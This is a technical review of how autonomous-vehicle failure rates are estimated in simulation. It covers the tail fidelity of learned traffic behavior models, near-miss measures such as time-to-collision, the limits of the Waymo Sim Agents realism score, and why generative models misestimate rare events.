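# Tail fidelity of learned behavior models and the estimation of failure rates from near misses

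## Background: failure rates, behavior models and near misses

A failure rate is the probability that a system fails in a given amount of use, such as a trip, a mile or an hour. For a self-driving car, the most important failure is a collision. Developers want to know the collision rate before they put the car on public roads, so they do much of their testing in simulation. A behavior model, a program that developers usually fit to recordings of real traffic, generates the drivers, cyclists and pedestrians around the car. The car is the agent under test. The car and the traffic react to each other, and the tester counts the collisions.

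A collision count can be no more accurate than the behavior model that produces it, and most models learn from recordings of almost entirely uneventful driving. Tail fidelity is how closely a model matches the real frequency of the rare behavior that leads to collisions. Researchers can also estimate failure rates without waiting for collisions, by measuring near misses, which are far more common, and extrapolating their statistics to the point of contact.

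### The failure rate as a probability

A trajectory records the position and speed of every road user at each time step of one trip. A distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome. If a million trips were sorted by the smallest gap the car left to another vehicle, most would have comfortable gaps and a few would have gaps close to zero. Those few trips form the tail of the distribution, and collisions are at its far end, where the gap is zero.

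Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the usual definition of the failure rate. They write x for the disturbances, which here means everything the surroundings do in the course of a trip, and f for the simulation that turns x into a trajectory of the whole scene, agent under test included. A safety property states exactly what must not happen. For aircraft, one such property is that two planes never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. The failure rate is then

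p = Pr[ f(x) violates the safety property ], where x follows the nominal model.

The nominal model is the behavior model that the tester takes as the true distribution of ordinary conditions. Experts can write it by hand, or a program can learn it from data. Either way, the failure rate p depends on both the agent, which is part of f, and the nominal model, which supplies x. The same car will therefore generally have a different failure rate under a different nominal model.

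TeraSim, an open-source traffic simulator from the University of Michigan, illustrates the whole procedure. At each step, TeraSim moves the surrounding traffic, a physics simulator computes what the car's sensors would register, and the driving software chooses its steering and braking. The car's new position then goes back to TeraSim for the next step, which makes the simulation a closed loop. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *TeraSim*, define the crash rate as crashes divided by miles driven. For their own measurement, they left out the sensors and gave the planning module of Autoware, an open-source driving system, the true positions of everything around the car. About 6,000 test episodes yielded a rate of 4.16 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 240 miles. Their figure for an average human driver is 1.86 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile, about 2,000 times lower.

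A crash rate measured in simulation can depend heavily on the simulated traffic. In one reported collision, a simulated driver cut in sharply and Autoware braked to a full stop, then pulled away so slowly that the car behind ran into it. Autoware's caution contributed, but the crash also required the following driver to fail to brake in time. The behavior model therefore has to reproduce how often real drivers fail in this way. Sun and colleagues calibrate such lapses to crash records. Still, a rate of one crash in 240 miles could result from a poor driving system, overly hostile traffic, or both, and the crash count alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

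### Why waiting for failures is slow

The simplest way to estimate p, called plain Monte Carlo, is to run N independent trips and divide the number that end in failure, k, by N. The estimate k/N is right on average, and *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) gives its variance as p(1 − p)/N. The relative error is the square root of this variance divided by p. For small p it is about 1/√(Np), where Np is the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, or about 100/p trips. At one failure per million trips, that is 100 million trips.

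Brute-force simulation is feasible when the simulation is simple enough. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) reports roughly 800 million simulations, run over three weeks to collect a reference sample of failures. In each one, a rule-following car with noisy sensors met one other vehicle at an intersection. The runs produced 5,020 failures, about one in 160,000. Full driving software runs far more slowly. Sun and colleagues needed 936 hours for 6,000 episodes, and at that pace 800 million would take about 14,000 years. They needed only 6,000 because they used importance sampling, which means they made dangerous behavior more frequent and corrected the count for it.

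The failure count is often zero. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Kochenderfer (2026) tested a commercial self-driving truck system in simulated merges and cut-ins. Plain Monte Carlo found no collisions, but two algorithms that deliberately search for failures found them in the same maneuvers, so the zero count did not mean that the simulated truck could not crash. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proves that with only 1/p samples, no deterministic test can reliably distinguish a car with accident probability p from one that never has accidents. This is because the first car has a (1 − p)^(1/p) chance of getting through 1/p trials without an accident, which is about 37% when p is small.

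A run without failures does set an upper limit, however. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) is very nearly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, the result is

p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for drug trials in which no one was harmed.

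If a developer simulates 100,000 trips of ten miles each, a million miles in all, and sees no crash, the upper bound on the crash rate is 3/100,000 per trip, or three crashes per million miles. If human drivers crash once per million miles, the developer has not ruled out that the car crashes three times as often as they do. Another 200,000 trips without a crash would lower the bound to the human rate, but a car exactly as safe as a human driver would have only a 5% chance of completing all 300,000 trips without a crash. To have a 90% chance, a car would have to crash no more than about once in 28 million miles.

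One crash per million miles is a reasonable round number for human drivers, though the rate depends on which crashes are counted. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, gives 6.18 million police-reported crashes over 3.29 trillion miles, or 1.9 per million miles. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, includes the many minor crashes that never reach the police and estimates 13.1 million crashes, or about 4 per million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a similar rate for human drivers, 4.06, from a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The last column below applies the rule of three to each kind of crash.

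| Kind of crash, US, 2024 | Counted by | Number | Miles per crash | Crash-free miles needed to match the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, including unreported | NSC | 13.1 million | 250,000 | 750,000 |
| Police-reported | NHTSA | 6.18 million | 530,000 | 1.6 million |
| With an injury | NHTSA | 1.68 million | 2 million | 5.9 million |
| With a death | NHTSA | 36,297 | 91 million | 272 million |

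*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, does the same calculation for deaths and arrives at 275 million miles, assuming nobody dies. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To measure a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

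The robotaxi company Waymo has since come close to the smaller distance, 275 million miles. It lists about 271 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its comparison with human drivers implies about three crashes with serious injuries, against about 58 expected at the human benchmark rate, so the rate of crashes that severe can now be estimated by counting them. But those miles came from years of public service, so they could not have informed the decision to begin it, and the results do not automatically apply to new software or a new city.

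### What behavior models learn from

Behavior models learn from trajectory logs, which record where each road user was at every instant. Many logs begin as video from roadside cameras. Software finds the vehicles in each frame, links them across frames, and converts their image positions to positions on the road. In *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation*, Abdel-Aty, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe the errors this process introduces. For instance, when a car passes behind an obstacle, the software may mistake it for a new car afterwards. Drone video is shot from directly overhead and is less distorted, but a flight lasts only about 20 minutes. In *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, Salah, Li and Wang (2026) favor roadside LiDAR for long unattended recording. It measures distance with laser pulses out to about 100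 meters, but loses range in heavy rain, fog and snow. Instrumented cars are another source. Self-driving cars have to track everyone around them, and researchers have used such data from San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles to study near misses.

Little of this material is public. Abdel-Aty and colleagues list thirteen open datasets of vehicle trajectories, totaling about 140 hours of video. Each hour records many vehicles, but at one police-reported crash per half million miles, the whole collection probably contains few crashes, if any.

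Developers build behavior models from such logs in several ways. The oldest models are hand-written rules. SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, moves its cars with formulas such as the Intelligent Driver Model, which computes a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and how fast that gap is closing. An engineer can read such a rule and adjust its few numbers to fit a log. Sun and colleagues consider such rules too simple to capture how people interact in traffic.

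Imitation replaces the formula with a neural network trained to predict what a recorded driver did next. A generative network learns a distribution over what might happen next, and the simulator samples from it. One such model, SMART, cuts trajectories into short pieces of motion and predicts the next piece much as a language model predicts the next word. Others use diffusion, in which a network turns random noise into plausible traffic in small steps. The two categories overlap, since generative networks also learn by copying recordings. The difference still matters for estimating a failure rate, because a model that always returns the most likely action gives no probability to an unlikely action that causes a crash, while a generative network gives it some probability, though that probability may be wrong.

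### Near misses, time-to-collision and post-encroachment time

A near miss is an event that almost ended in a collision. Salah and colleagues place near misses at the top of a severity scale and interactions, the ordinary encounters of road users, at the bottom. Some interactions are conflicts, which Abdel-Aty and colleagues define as observable events that could end in a crash unless someone slows down, changes lanes or accelerates. A near miss is a conflict severe enough to deserve a closer look. In practice, researchers compute a surrogate safety measure, which measures how close the event came to a collision, and call the event a near miss if the value falls below a threshold.

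The best-known measure is time-to-collision (TTC), the seconds until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction. For one car following another,

TTC = d / (v_F − v_L),

where d is the gap between the cars, v_F the speed of the follower and v_L the speed of the leader. If the follower is no faster than the leader, no collision lies ahead and TTC has no value.

Two cars 30 m apart and closing at 10 m/s have a time to collision (TTC) of 3 seconds. A common threshold for a near miss is a TTC of 1.5 seconds, so this event does not yet count as one. If neither driver changes speed, the gap shrinks to 15 m after 1.5 seconds and the TTC reaches the threshold. To avoid contact with a leader at constant speed, the follower must brake at a rate of at least the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap. Over those 1.5 seconds, the required braking rises from a mild 1.7 m/s²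 to a firm 3.3 m/s².

For paths that cross, researchers more often use post-encroachment time (PET), the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it:

PET = t₂ − t₁,

where t₁ is the moment the first road user leaves the shared area and t₂ the moment the second arrives. If a left-turning car clears the oncoming lane at 12.0 seconds and an oncoming car reaches the same patch of road at 13.2 seconds, PET is 1.2 seconds. PET involves no assumption about what anyone would have done next, but nobody can know its value until the encounter is over. TTC is available while the danger lasts, and it rests on the assumption of constant motion. Thresholds vary too. Salah and colleagues report studies that count a PET of up to 6 seconds, which takes in a good deal of fairly ordinary driving.

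Time to collision (TTC) falls to zero as two road users approach a collision, and a post-encroachment time (PET) of zero means that the second reached the point where their paths cross just as the first was leaving it. Researchers can therefore collect many small values, fit a curve from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, and extend it to zero to estimate the probability of contact.

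Both ways of estimating a failure rate rely on something that is hard to see in ordinary data. Abdel-Aty and colleagues warn that driving models may produce too many or too few dangerous events if nobody calibrated them with safety in mind. The questions are therefore whether a behavior model produces rare behavior as often as real people do, and whether near misses can stand in for failures that nobody has seen.

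## What tail fidelity is and why common realism scores miss it

Whether a behavior model produces dangerous behavior as often as real people do can be put as a single number. Let F be the set of behaviors in the surrounding traffic that make the agent under test fail. Tail fidelity is measured by the ratio

r = q(F) / p(F),

where q(F) is the probability that the behavior model gives to this set and p(F) is its probability on real roads. A tester who uses the model as the nominal model will compute q(F) as the failure rate, while the true rate is p(F). At r = 1 the estimate is right, and at r = 0.01 it is a hundred times too low. The plain difference q(F) − p(F) would be no use here, because two probabilities near one in a million always differ by very little.

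The set F depends on the agent. A car that brakes late fails when the driver ahead stops hard, and a car that stops abruptly for no reason fails when the driver behind is looking at a phone. A traffic model with realistic hard braking but no distracted drivers could have a ratio near 1 for the first car and near 0 for the second. Because the ratio is a total over all of F, a surplus of rear-end crashes can cancel a shortage of side impacts. The two may no longer cancel after the driving software changes.

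Tail fidelity is easy to confuse with average realism, diversity, and the plausibility of individual crashes. Average realism is how closely a simulator matches real traffic over all behavior, weighted by how often each kind occurs, so ordinary driving dominates it. Diversity means that repeated runs from the same starting point turn out differently, but a model can produce 32 different ways of crossing an intersection that are all safe. A simulated crash can have plausible speeds and a plausible driver error, which helps an engineer looking for faults in the software, but the crash alone doesn't show whether it should happen once in ten thousand trips or once in ten million.

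### A hundredfold error in an average measure

Statisticians often compare two distributions by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln[ p(x) / q(x) ].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, over outcomes drawn from the real distribution p, of the logarithm of the ratio between each outcome's probability under p and its probability under the model. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Training a generative network to make recorded data as probable as possible in effect minimizes this divergence.

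Suppose a dangerous behavior has a true probability of 10⁻⁶ per trip, the model gives it 10⁻⁸, and the model is otherwise perfect. If this behavior is what causes failures, the computed failure rate is a hundred times too low. The KL divergence is

10⁻⁶ ln(100) + (1 − 10⁻⁶) ln[ (1 − 10⁻⁶) / (1 − 10⁻⁸) ] ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ nats.

If drivers change lanes on 10% of trips and a model has them do so on 10.1%, the divergence is about 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ nats. This trivial error produces a larger divergence than a hundredfold error in the crash rate.

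The Hellinger distance H works with square roots, which gives small probabilities more weight:

H² = ½ Σ ( √p(x) − √q(x) )².

The Hellinger distance H runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. In the example it is about 0.0006. A small H limits the error on F, since √q(F) and √p(F) can differ by at most √2 · H, but the limit is loose. Even with H = 0.01, an extremely close fit, the model could give a one-in-a-million behavior any probability from zero to about 230 times the true value.

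Both measures assume that p is known, but in practice the tester has only a finite set of recordings. A set of 44,520 scenes has a 96% chance of containing no example of a behavior that occurs once in a million scenes. When it contains none, the faulty model gets a slightly better likelihood than the true distribution, because it assigned less probability to the behavior that did not occur. Getting 20-to-1 evidence against the faulty model would take about 830,000 scenes on average.

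### How the Sim Agents Challenge scores realism

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used public benchmark with 44,520 scored test scenes. A competing model receives a map and about one second of recorded traffic. It must then simulate the next eight seconds in closed loop for every road user present, up to 128 of them. It produces 32 of these simulations, called rollouts, for each scene.

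The recording contains only one continuation of each scene, so nobody can compare the simulated distribution with the real one directly. Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, which sets out the current rules, describes the substitute. For each road user and each measured feature, such as speed, the evaluator makes a histogram of the values in the 32 rollouts and looks up how probable the recorded value is. Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, write the score as

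score = Σ w_d · [ Π P_d(recorded value) ]^(1/|V|).

Here P_d is the histogram for feature d and w_d is that feature's weight. The product runs over V, the set of all scored road users and time steps, and the exponent turns it into a geometric mean.

The current metrics date from 2025 and cover ten features. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) lists the weights as 0.25 for whether a road user collides, 0.25 for whether it leaves the road, 0.10 for time to collision (TTC) and 0.05 for running a red light. These four safety features make up 0.65 of the score. The remaining 0.35 covers speeds, accelerations, the distance to the nearest object and the distance to the road edge.

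Waymo's *Challenges* page says there is no formal contest in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open. The best models now have nearly equal scores. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists 0.7855 for the leader on the 2025 leaderboard and 0.7852 for the runner-up. Ahmadi and colleagues reached 0.7867 by using the score itself as the training reward, though they counted the traffic-light term as perfect for every model, which raises all their figures slightly. In a 2024 paper that predates the current metrics, an exact copy of the recorded future scored 0.833, and even a copy falls short of 1 because the histograms pool all time steps. Ahmadi and colleagues suspect that inadequacies in the metric may partly explain why the top models' scores have leveled off.

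### What the score can detect

The score can reveal large errors. If simulated road users collide in 10% of rollouts and recorded ones almost never collide, the histogram gives the recorded, collision-free future a probability of about 0.9, which lowers the collision term.

Ahmadi and colleagues report a standard error of about 0.0003 for the score on the full validation set. The collision term has a weight of 0.25, so the collision probability per road user must change by about 0.0013, or one in 750, to shift the score by that much. A vehicle that collides in one of every 750 eight-second scenes would crash about once every 100 minutes of driving. Human drivers have one police-reported crash per 530,000 miles, so at 25 miles per hour they go more than ten thousand times longer between such crashes. Comparing two models on the same scenes would make the test somewhat more sensitive, but hardly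 by a factor of ten thousand.

The histograms also limit how low an estimated probability can be. In the original version of the challenge, Montali and colleagues added 0.1 to the count in every bin so that no recorded value would have zero probability. If none of 32 rollouts contains a collision, a two-bin histogram therefore puts the chance of a collision at 0.1/32.2, or 0.3%. A model whose drivers crash once in a million scenes will nearly always get the same estimate as one whose drivers never crash.

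The TTC term appears to do little to fill the gap, even though near misses are much more common than crashes. In the 2023 results, a baseline that moved everyone along random paths scored 0.734 on TTC, against 0.832 for the winning entry and 0.881 for a copy of the recordings. The same baseline scored only 0.155 overall. Presumably most road users at most moments have nobody to run into, and any model gets those moments right. The 2025 version restricts the term to vehicles, which may help.

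Scoring each feature separately can also miss errors in how often features occur together. Many crashes require both a short gap and a late reaction at the same moment. A model could reproduce the frequency of each but combine them far too rarely, and the separate histograms would still match.

### High scores with too many collisions

In *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) report results that allow a direct comparison of the score with collision counts. They counted collisions among all moving road users in a random 2% of the validation scenes. The models tested were the generative model SMART and CAT-K, a version of SMART trained further in closed loop. Each was run with and without CRAFT, the team's own add-on, in which a second network steers the simulator away from actions that this network rates as abnormal.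 The last column gives the Jensen–Shannon distance, a symmetric measure related to the KL divergence, between the distributions of simulated and recorded distances to the nearest road user.

| Traffic | Realism score | Scenes with a collision | Multiple of recorded share | Mismatch in distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | – | 5.2% | 1 | 0 |
| SMART | 0.763 | 15.1% | 2.9 | 0.0056 |
| CAT-K | 0.765 | 15.7% | 3.0 | 0.0053 |
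| SMART with CRAFT | 0.719 | 11.9% | 2.3 | 0.0072 |
| CAT-K with CRAFT | 0.719 | 10.8% | 2.1 | 0.0069 |

CAT-K has the highest realism score and the closest match in distances, but also the most collisions. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) similarly reports that a SMART model got the highest realism score, 0.755, but had a higher collision rate than agents trained mainly by driving against copies of themselves.

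Wang and colleagues say CRAFT scores lower because the metric rewards imitating the recordings, even when the recorded behavior makes no sense in the simulated scene. In one of their examples, a recorded car slows down, probably for an obstacle outside the sensors' view. With CAT-K, the simulated car also slows and then stops in the middle of an empty road, which scores 0.61. With CRAFT, it keeps driving and scores 0.51.

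This is probably only part of the explanation. With CRAFT, the average position error over CAT-K's 32 rollouts was 3.5 meters and the error of the best rollout was 3.3, so the rollouts must have been nearly alike. Without CRAFT, the errors were 3.9 and 2.0 meters. Montali and colleagues found that 32 varied rollouts scored 11% better than 32 copies of the most likely one. CRAFT may therefore have lost points because its rollouts were less varied, and variety has no fixed relationship to the number of collisions.

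The recorded figure of 5.2% is also suspect. It would mean a collision about every two and a half minutes of recording, far more often than in any city's traffic. *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) notes that many of the recorded collisions and road departures are likely annotation artifacts. The boxes that software draws around two cars can overlap when the cars do not touch. The multiples in the table are therefore not values of r. If most of the recorded collisions are false, the true excess of simulated crashes could be far greater than threefold, unless the models have learned to reproduce the overlaps too.

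These artifacts directly affect the score. The same paper cites an earlier analysis of a hypothetical model that behaves exactly like the recorded humans but never collides or leaves the road. That model would score 0.72, while one that also reproduced the recorded collisions would score 0.82. So the collision term depends heavily on how well a model matches errors in the data.

Several entrants in the 2023 challenge discarded simulated futures in which road users collided. Montali and colleagues describe this as "trimming the tail of the distribution", because distracted drivers exist and a poor driving system should collide with some of them in simulation. Some of the discarded collisions could also have been the tested car's fault, in which case discarding them would make the car look safer than it is. Montali and colleagues add that the dataset has few examples from the tail of real driving,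 and suggest mining driving data for more close calls and collisions.

### Learned distributions at very small probabilities

A direct test of the tail must measure how often people do things that a model rates as nearly impossible. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) ran such a test on the models of that time in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*. Many planning systems draw a tube around another car's predicted path, wide enough that the car should stay inside it with probability 1 − δ. If δ is 0.001 for every ten seconds of driving, a car will leave its tube about once every three hours. Cheng and colleagues argue that safety requires a δ of about 10⁻⁸, or one violation in about 30 years of continuous driving. Almost all the work they reviewed used a δ of 0.001 or higher.

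Their data came from highD, which contains drone recordings of German highways. They cut it into ten-second trajectories, and for each test trajectory they kept training examples that had similar surroundings and whose first two seconds matched to within two feet. They also told the models which lane each driver was heading for, and checked the predictions only two seconds ahead. These conditions were more favorable than any real car would have. A perfectly calibrated model would have as many violations as δ implies.

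The models failed at different levels:

- A Gaussian, or bell curve, was roughly valid down to δ = 0.01 and highly inaccurate below it. Mixtures of two to four Gaussians did no better at low δ.
- The "noisy rational" model, in which people choose nearly optimal actions, reduced to a Gaussian in this setting and had the same fault.
- Quantile regression, which fits the edge of the tube without assuming a shape for the distribution, did well above δ = 0.1 and then deteriorated quickly.
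- Scenario optimization, which builds the tube from observed examples, was cautious, with about 5% violations where it predicted 14%. But 40,000 trajectories took it only to δ ≈ 10⁻⁴.

Cheng and colleagues report that the error for rare events is often several orders of magnitude. Widening the tube was impractical because, at δ ≈ 10⁻⁷, the Gaussian tube around a car keeping its lane spread into the neighboring lanes, so other cars could hardly drive beside it.

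Quantile regression improved slowly with more data. The smallest δ at which it remained accurate fell in proportion to 1/N, where N is the amount of data. If this trend continues to 10⁻⁸, quantile regression would need trillions of kilometers of driving data, but highD is far too small to check any model at that level. For comparison, all the vehicles in the United States together covered about 5 trillion kilometers in 2018. Most violations, in which a driver leaves the predicted tube, also do not lead to a crash.

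The experiment is more than five years old and did not include the kind of model that leads today's benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues discussed generative networks but did not test them on the highway data. They noted that these networks can omit parts of the true distribution, and that drawing 10⁸ samples at 0.05 seconds each would take about two months. Sampling time matters much less to a tester working offline than to a car that must decide at once.

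Counts by Wang and colleagues partly update this picture. In CAT-K's simulations, 3.4% of moving road users collided, against 0.56% in the recordings, and both rates are far above 10⁻⁸. The two tests measure different things, and the recorded share is unreliable, but the newer models evidently still have trouble with events common enough that data are plentiful. They also produce too many collisions, so a tester cannot assume that a learned model will always make a car look too safe.

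### Can rules bound the rare part?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that human behavior should not be modeled purely as a random process, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. In a side experiment, they drew 10,000 points from a Gaussian, fitted a Gaussian to them, and tested the fit on 10 million new points. The fit predicted violations very well, even at levels too rare for 10,000 points to show. When they added uneven noise to the data, violations at low δ were about ten times as frequent as predicted. A modest sample can therefore determine a tail if the shape of the distribution is known. Nobody knows the shape for human driving, however, and a method that assumes no shape needs data in proportion to 1/δ.

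Cheng and colleagues cite a theorem under which the data needed to guarantee an error below δ must grow at least as fast as 1/δ. But the theorem applies to guarantees that hold for every distribution, so a method that makes correct assumptions about the distribution might need less data. A failure rate is also a probability, so no one can compute it without assigning probabilities to rare behavior.

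They propose combining learned predictions with prior knowledge, expressed as contracts that road users "must surely obey". For example, a driver must not pretend to yield to a merging car and then speed up to hit it. The learned part would predict what people usually do, and the contracts would exclude dangerous departures from that behavior.

Suppose that someone nearby breaks the contract with probability v in any ten-second window. Then

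failure rate ≤ (failure rate when everyone obeys) + v.

This helps because it replaces the unknown shape of a tail with a single number, v, which a tester can estimate by counting. By the rule of three, 300 million windows without a breach would put v below 10⁻⁸ with 95% confidence. That is about 830,000 hours of observation, which is a lot but far less than trillions of kilometers would take.

But people break rules far more often than this. Software used by Wang and colleagues flagged 20.7% of recorded scenes for vehicles that ran a red light or stood still at a green one. Most of these may be detection errors or harmless hesitation, but even one real breach in a thousand flagged scenes would leave v thousands of times too high. With a realistic v, the bound is correct but too weak to be useful, because most breaches do not end in a crash.

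Physical limits are more dependable. No car can brake harder than its tires allow, so a model can safely give such motion a probability of zero. But a driver who runs a red light or drifts out of a lane while reading a message breaks no physical limit. A model that excludes this behavior by rule has r close to zero for every crash the behavior causes. To do better, the model needs the frequency of each kind of lapse and the chance that it leads to a collision.

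## Why models fitted to ordinary data get rare behavior wrong

A learned behavior model has to get the frequency of each lapse from its training data. Several errors can arise between the recording and the simulation, some making dangerous behavior too rare and others making it too common. Because these errors can partly cancel, correcting only one may move r, the ratio of simulated to real failure probability, further from 1.

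### A few dangerous examples barely change the fit

Developers usually fit a generative network by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the recorded data most probable. Hickling and Prangle (2024), in *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows*, write the quantity to minimize as

J(θ) = −Σ log q(xᵢ; θ),

where xᵢ is the i-th recorded event and q is the model's probability density with parameters θ. Every event contributes one term to the sum. A type of behavior therefore counts in proportion to how often it occurs, however dangerous it is.

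Suppose a log holds a million accelerations. All but ten follow a Gaussian centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1 m/s², and the other ten are emergency stops at −8 m/s², so the real frequency of such a stop is 10⁻⁵. Including the ten stops raises the standard deviation of the fitted Gaussian only from 1 to 1.0003 m/s². Under this fit, the probability of braking at 8 m/s² or harder is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is only 2% higher than without the stops and about 16 billion times too low.

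A Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponentially falling sides, fits the tail far better. Fitted to the same log, it gives the hard stops a probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, about twice their real frequency. The total log-likelihood of the ten stops is 224 higher than under the Gaussian. But the log-likelihood of each ordinary acceleration is 0.048 lower on average, which adds up to about 48,000 over a million events. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the Gaussian.

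A neural network can avoid this choice, because it can add a small separate bump at −8 m/s² without disturbing the rest of the curve. The bump raises the total log-likelihood by about 200, which is only 0.0002 per event over a million events. A developer who stops training once the average levels off may therefore stop before the network learns the bump. *Marginal Tail-Adaptive Normalizing Flows* (Laszkiewicz, Lederer and Fischer, 2022) observes that deep generative models tend to concentrate on the body of a distribution, and that fitting a full parametric model to all the data gives a biased estimate of how fast the tail falls.

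Maximum likelihood does not consistently underestimate or overestimate rare behavior. When it leaves the tail almost undetermined, the estimate there depends mostly on the assumed shape of the distribution. In the example, the Gaussian made hard braking too rare, while the Laplace distribution made it too common. Most generative networks start from Gaussian noise, so they probably underestimate rare behavior more often than they overestimate it.

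### Light-tailed noise gives light-tailed output

A normalizing flow is a generative network that draws random noise Z, usually from a Gaussian, and converts it into data with a learned, invertible function T. The choice of noise limits how heavy the tail of the output can be, and this limit follows from two definitions.

A function T is Lipschitz if there is a constant L such that

|T(a) − T(b)| ≤ L · |a − b| for all a and b.

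A network built from linear layers and the standard activation functions has a constant L such that two outputs are never more than L times as far apart as the inputs that produced them.

A random variable X is light-tailed if the average of e^(λX) is finite for at least one λ > 0, and heavy-tailed if it is infinite for every λ > 0. The probability that a heavy-tailed variable exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. The Gaussian is light-tailed, while Student's t-distribution is heavy-tailed because its tail falls only as a power of the distance from the center.

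Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues (2020), in *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows*, prove that a Lipschitz function can never turn light-tailed noise into heavy-tailed output. For noise that is light-tailed in both directions, such as a Gaussian, the argument takes two steps. Setting b = 0 in the definition gives T(z) ≤ T(0) + L|z|. Therefore

E[e^(λT(Z))] ≤ e^(λT(0)) · E[e^(λL|Z|)].

The right-hand side is finite when λ is small enough, because Z is light-tailed, so the left-hand side is finite too. A function that turns light-tailed noise into heavy-tailed data must therefore become arbitrarily steep.

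Engel, Lee and Stillman (2026), in *Financial Tail Risk Beyond Lipschitz Continuity via Semi-Discrete Optimal Transport*, give an explicit bound for Gaussian noise:

P( |T(Z) − m| > t ) ≤ 2 exp( −t² / 2L² ),

where m is the median output. At a distance of 5L from the median, the probability is at most 7 in a million. At 10L it is at most 4 × 10⁻²², whereas a tail that falls as 1/t² would only have shrunk to a quarter. The bound applies equally to diffusion models and to generative adversarial networks, which learn by trying to fool a second network.

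Jaini and colleagues also showed the effect in an experiment, training a Real-NVP flow on 10,000 points drawn from a two-dimensional t-distribution. They measured the tail with a coefficient γ, defined so that an event ten times rarer is 10^γ times larger. The true distribution had γ = 0.81 (a factor of 6.5), and the flow's Gaussian input noise had γ = 0.15 (a factor of 1.4). The trained flow also had γ = 0.15, and adding more layers did not help. The flow's average log-likelihood on test data differed from that of the true distribution by only 0.13.

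Researchers have since changed the noise, the network and the data to get around the theorem. Jaini and colleagues replaced the Gaussian noise with t-distributed noise and learned the heaviness of its tails during training, which brought γ to 0.80. This makes every output variable heavy-tailed, so Laszkiewicz and colleagues gave each variable its own noise. Hickling and Prangle objected that extreme inputs produce extreme gradients, which make a network hard to train, so they kept the Gaussian noise and added a non-Lipschitz final layer. They reported better fits than earlier methods, especially when the data have many variables or very heavy tails.

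Pachebat (2026), in *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching*, transforms the data before training instead. Flow matching is a relative of diffusion in which a network learns the velocities that carry noise to data. Pachebat replaces each value x by

φ(x) = sign(x) · log(1 + |x|),

trains on the results, and applies the inverse of φ to whatever the network generates. The logarithm turns a power-law tail into an exponential one. That is still heavier than any tail a Lipschitz network can produce from Gaussian noise, so the match cannot be exact, but an exponential tail is light by the definition above and much easier to approximate. In a benchmark of 144 configurations and 2,880 runs, this was the only method that never diverged severely, and it was also the most accurate at extreme quantiles.

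Score-based models, also called diffusion models, have a related difficulty. They learn to generate data by starting from Gaussian noise and removing the noise step by step. But heavy-tailed data remain heavy-tailed after any finite amount of Gaussian noise is added, so a Gaussian starting point has the wrong tail however long the process runs. Fassina, Cardoso and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Score-based generative models for Heavy-tailed Distributions*, start from a flow adapted to heavy tails and stop the denoising slightly early. They prove a bound on the remaining error for any data distribution and demonstrate the method on synthetic data.

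Engel and colleagues don't require continuity and use a function that jumps between regions. On simulated stock returns, its tails were 0.85 to 0.94 times as large as the real ones. The trained networks in the comparison shrank or inflated the tails by amounts that varied widely between training runs. All these gains come from finance, weather or artificial data, and it is unclear how much would carry over to traffic.

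### Bounded speeds and coinciding lapses

The theorem may not matter for traffic. Speed and braking have physical limits, and a variable with an upper limit is always light-tailed, because e^(λX) then has an upper limit too. Some behavior models also avoid the problem by design. SMART, for example, picks each motion from a finite list, so it can assign any probability to any motion on the list. Engel and colleagues concede that even in finance the theorem matters little at the quantiles people use to measure risk, where a moderate L is enough.

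The objection is correct for single variables. A fitted Gaussian can still underestimate the frequency of hard braking by a factor of billions, as in the example above, but this is a poor fit within a limited range, which a better network could correct. However, crashes often result from several ordinary lapses at once, and how often lapses coincide depends on the statistical dependence between them.

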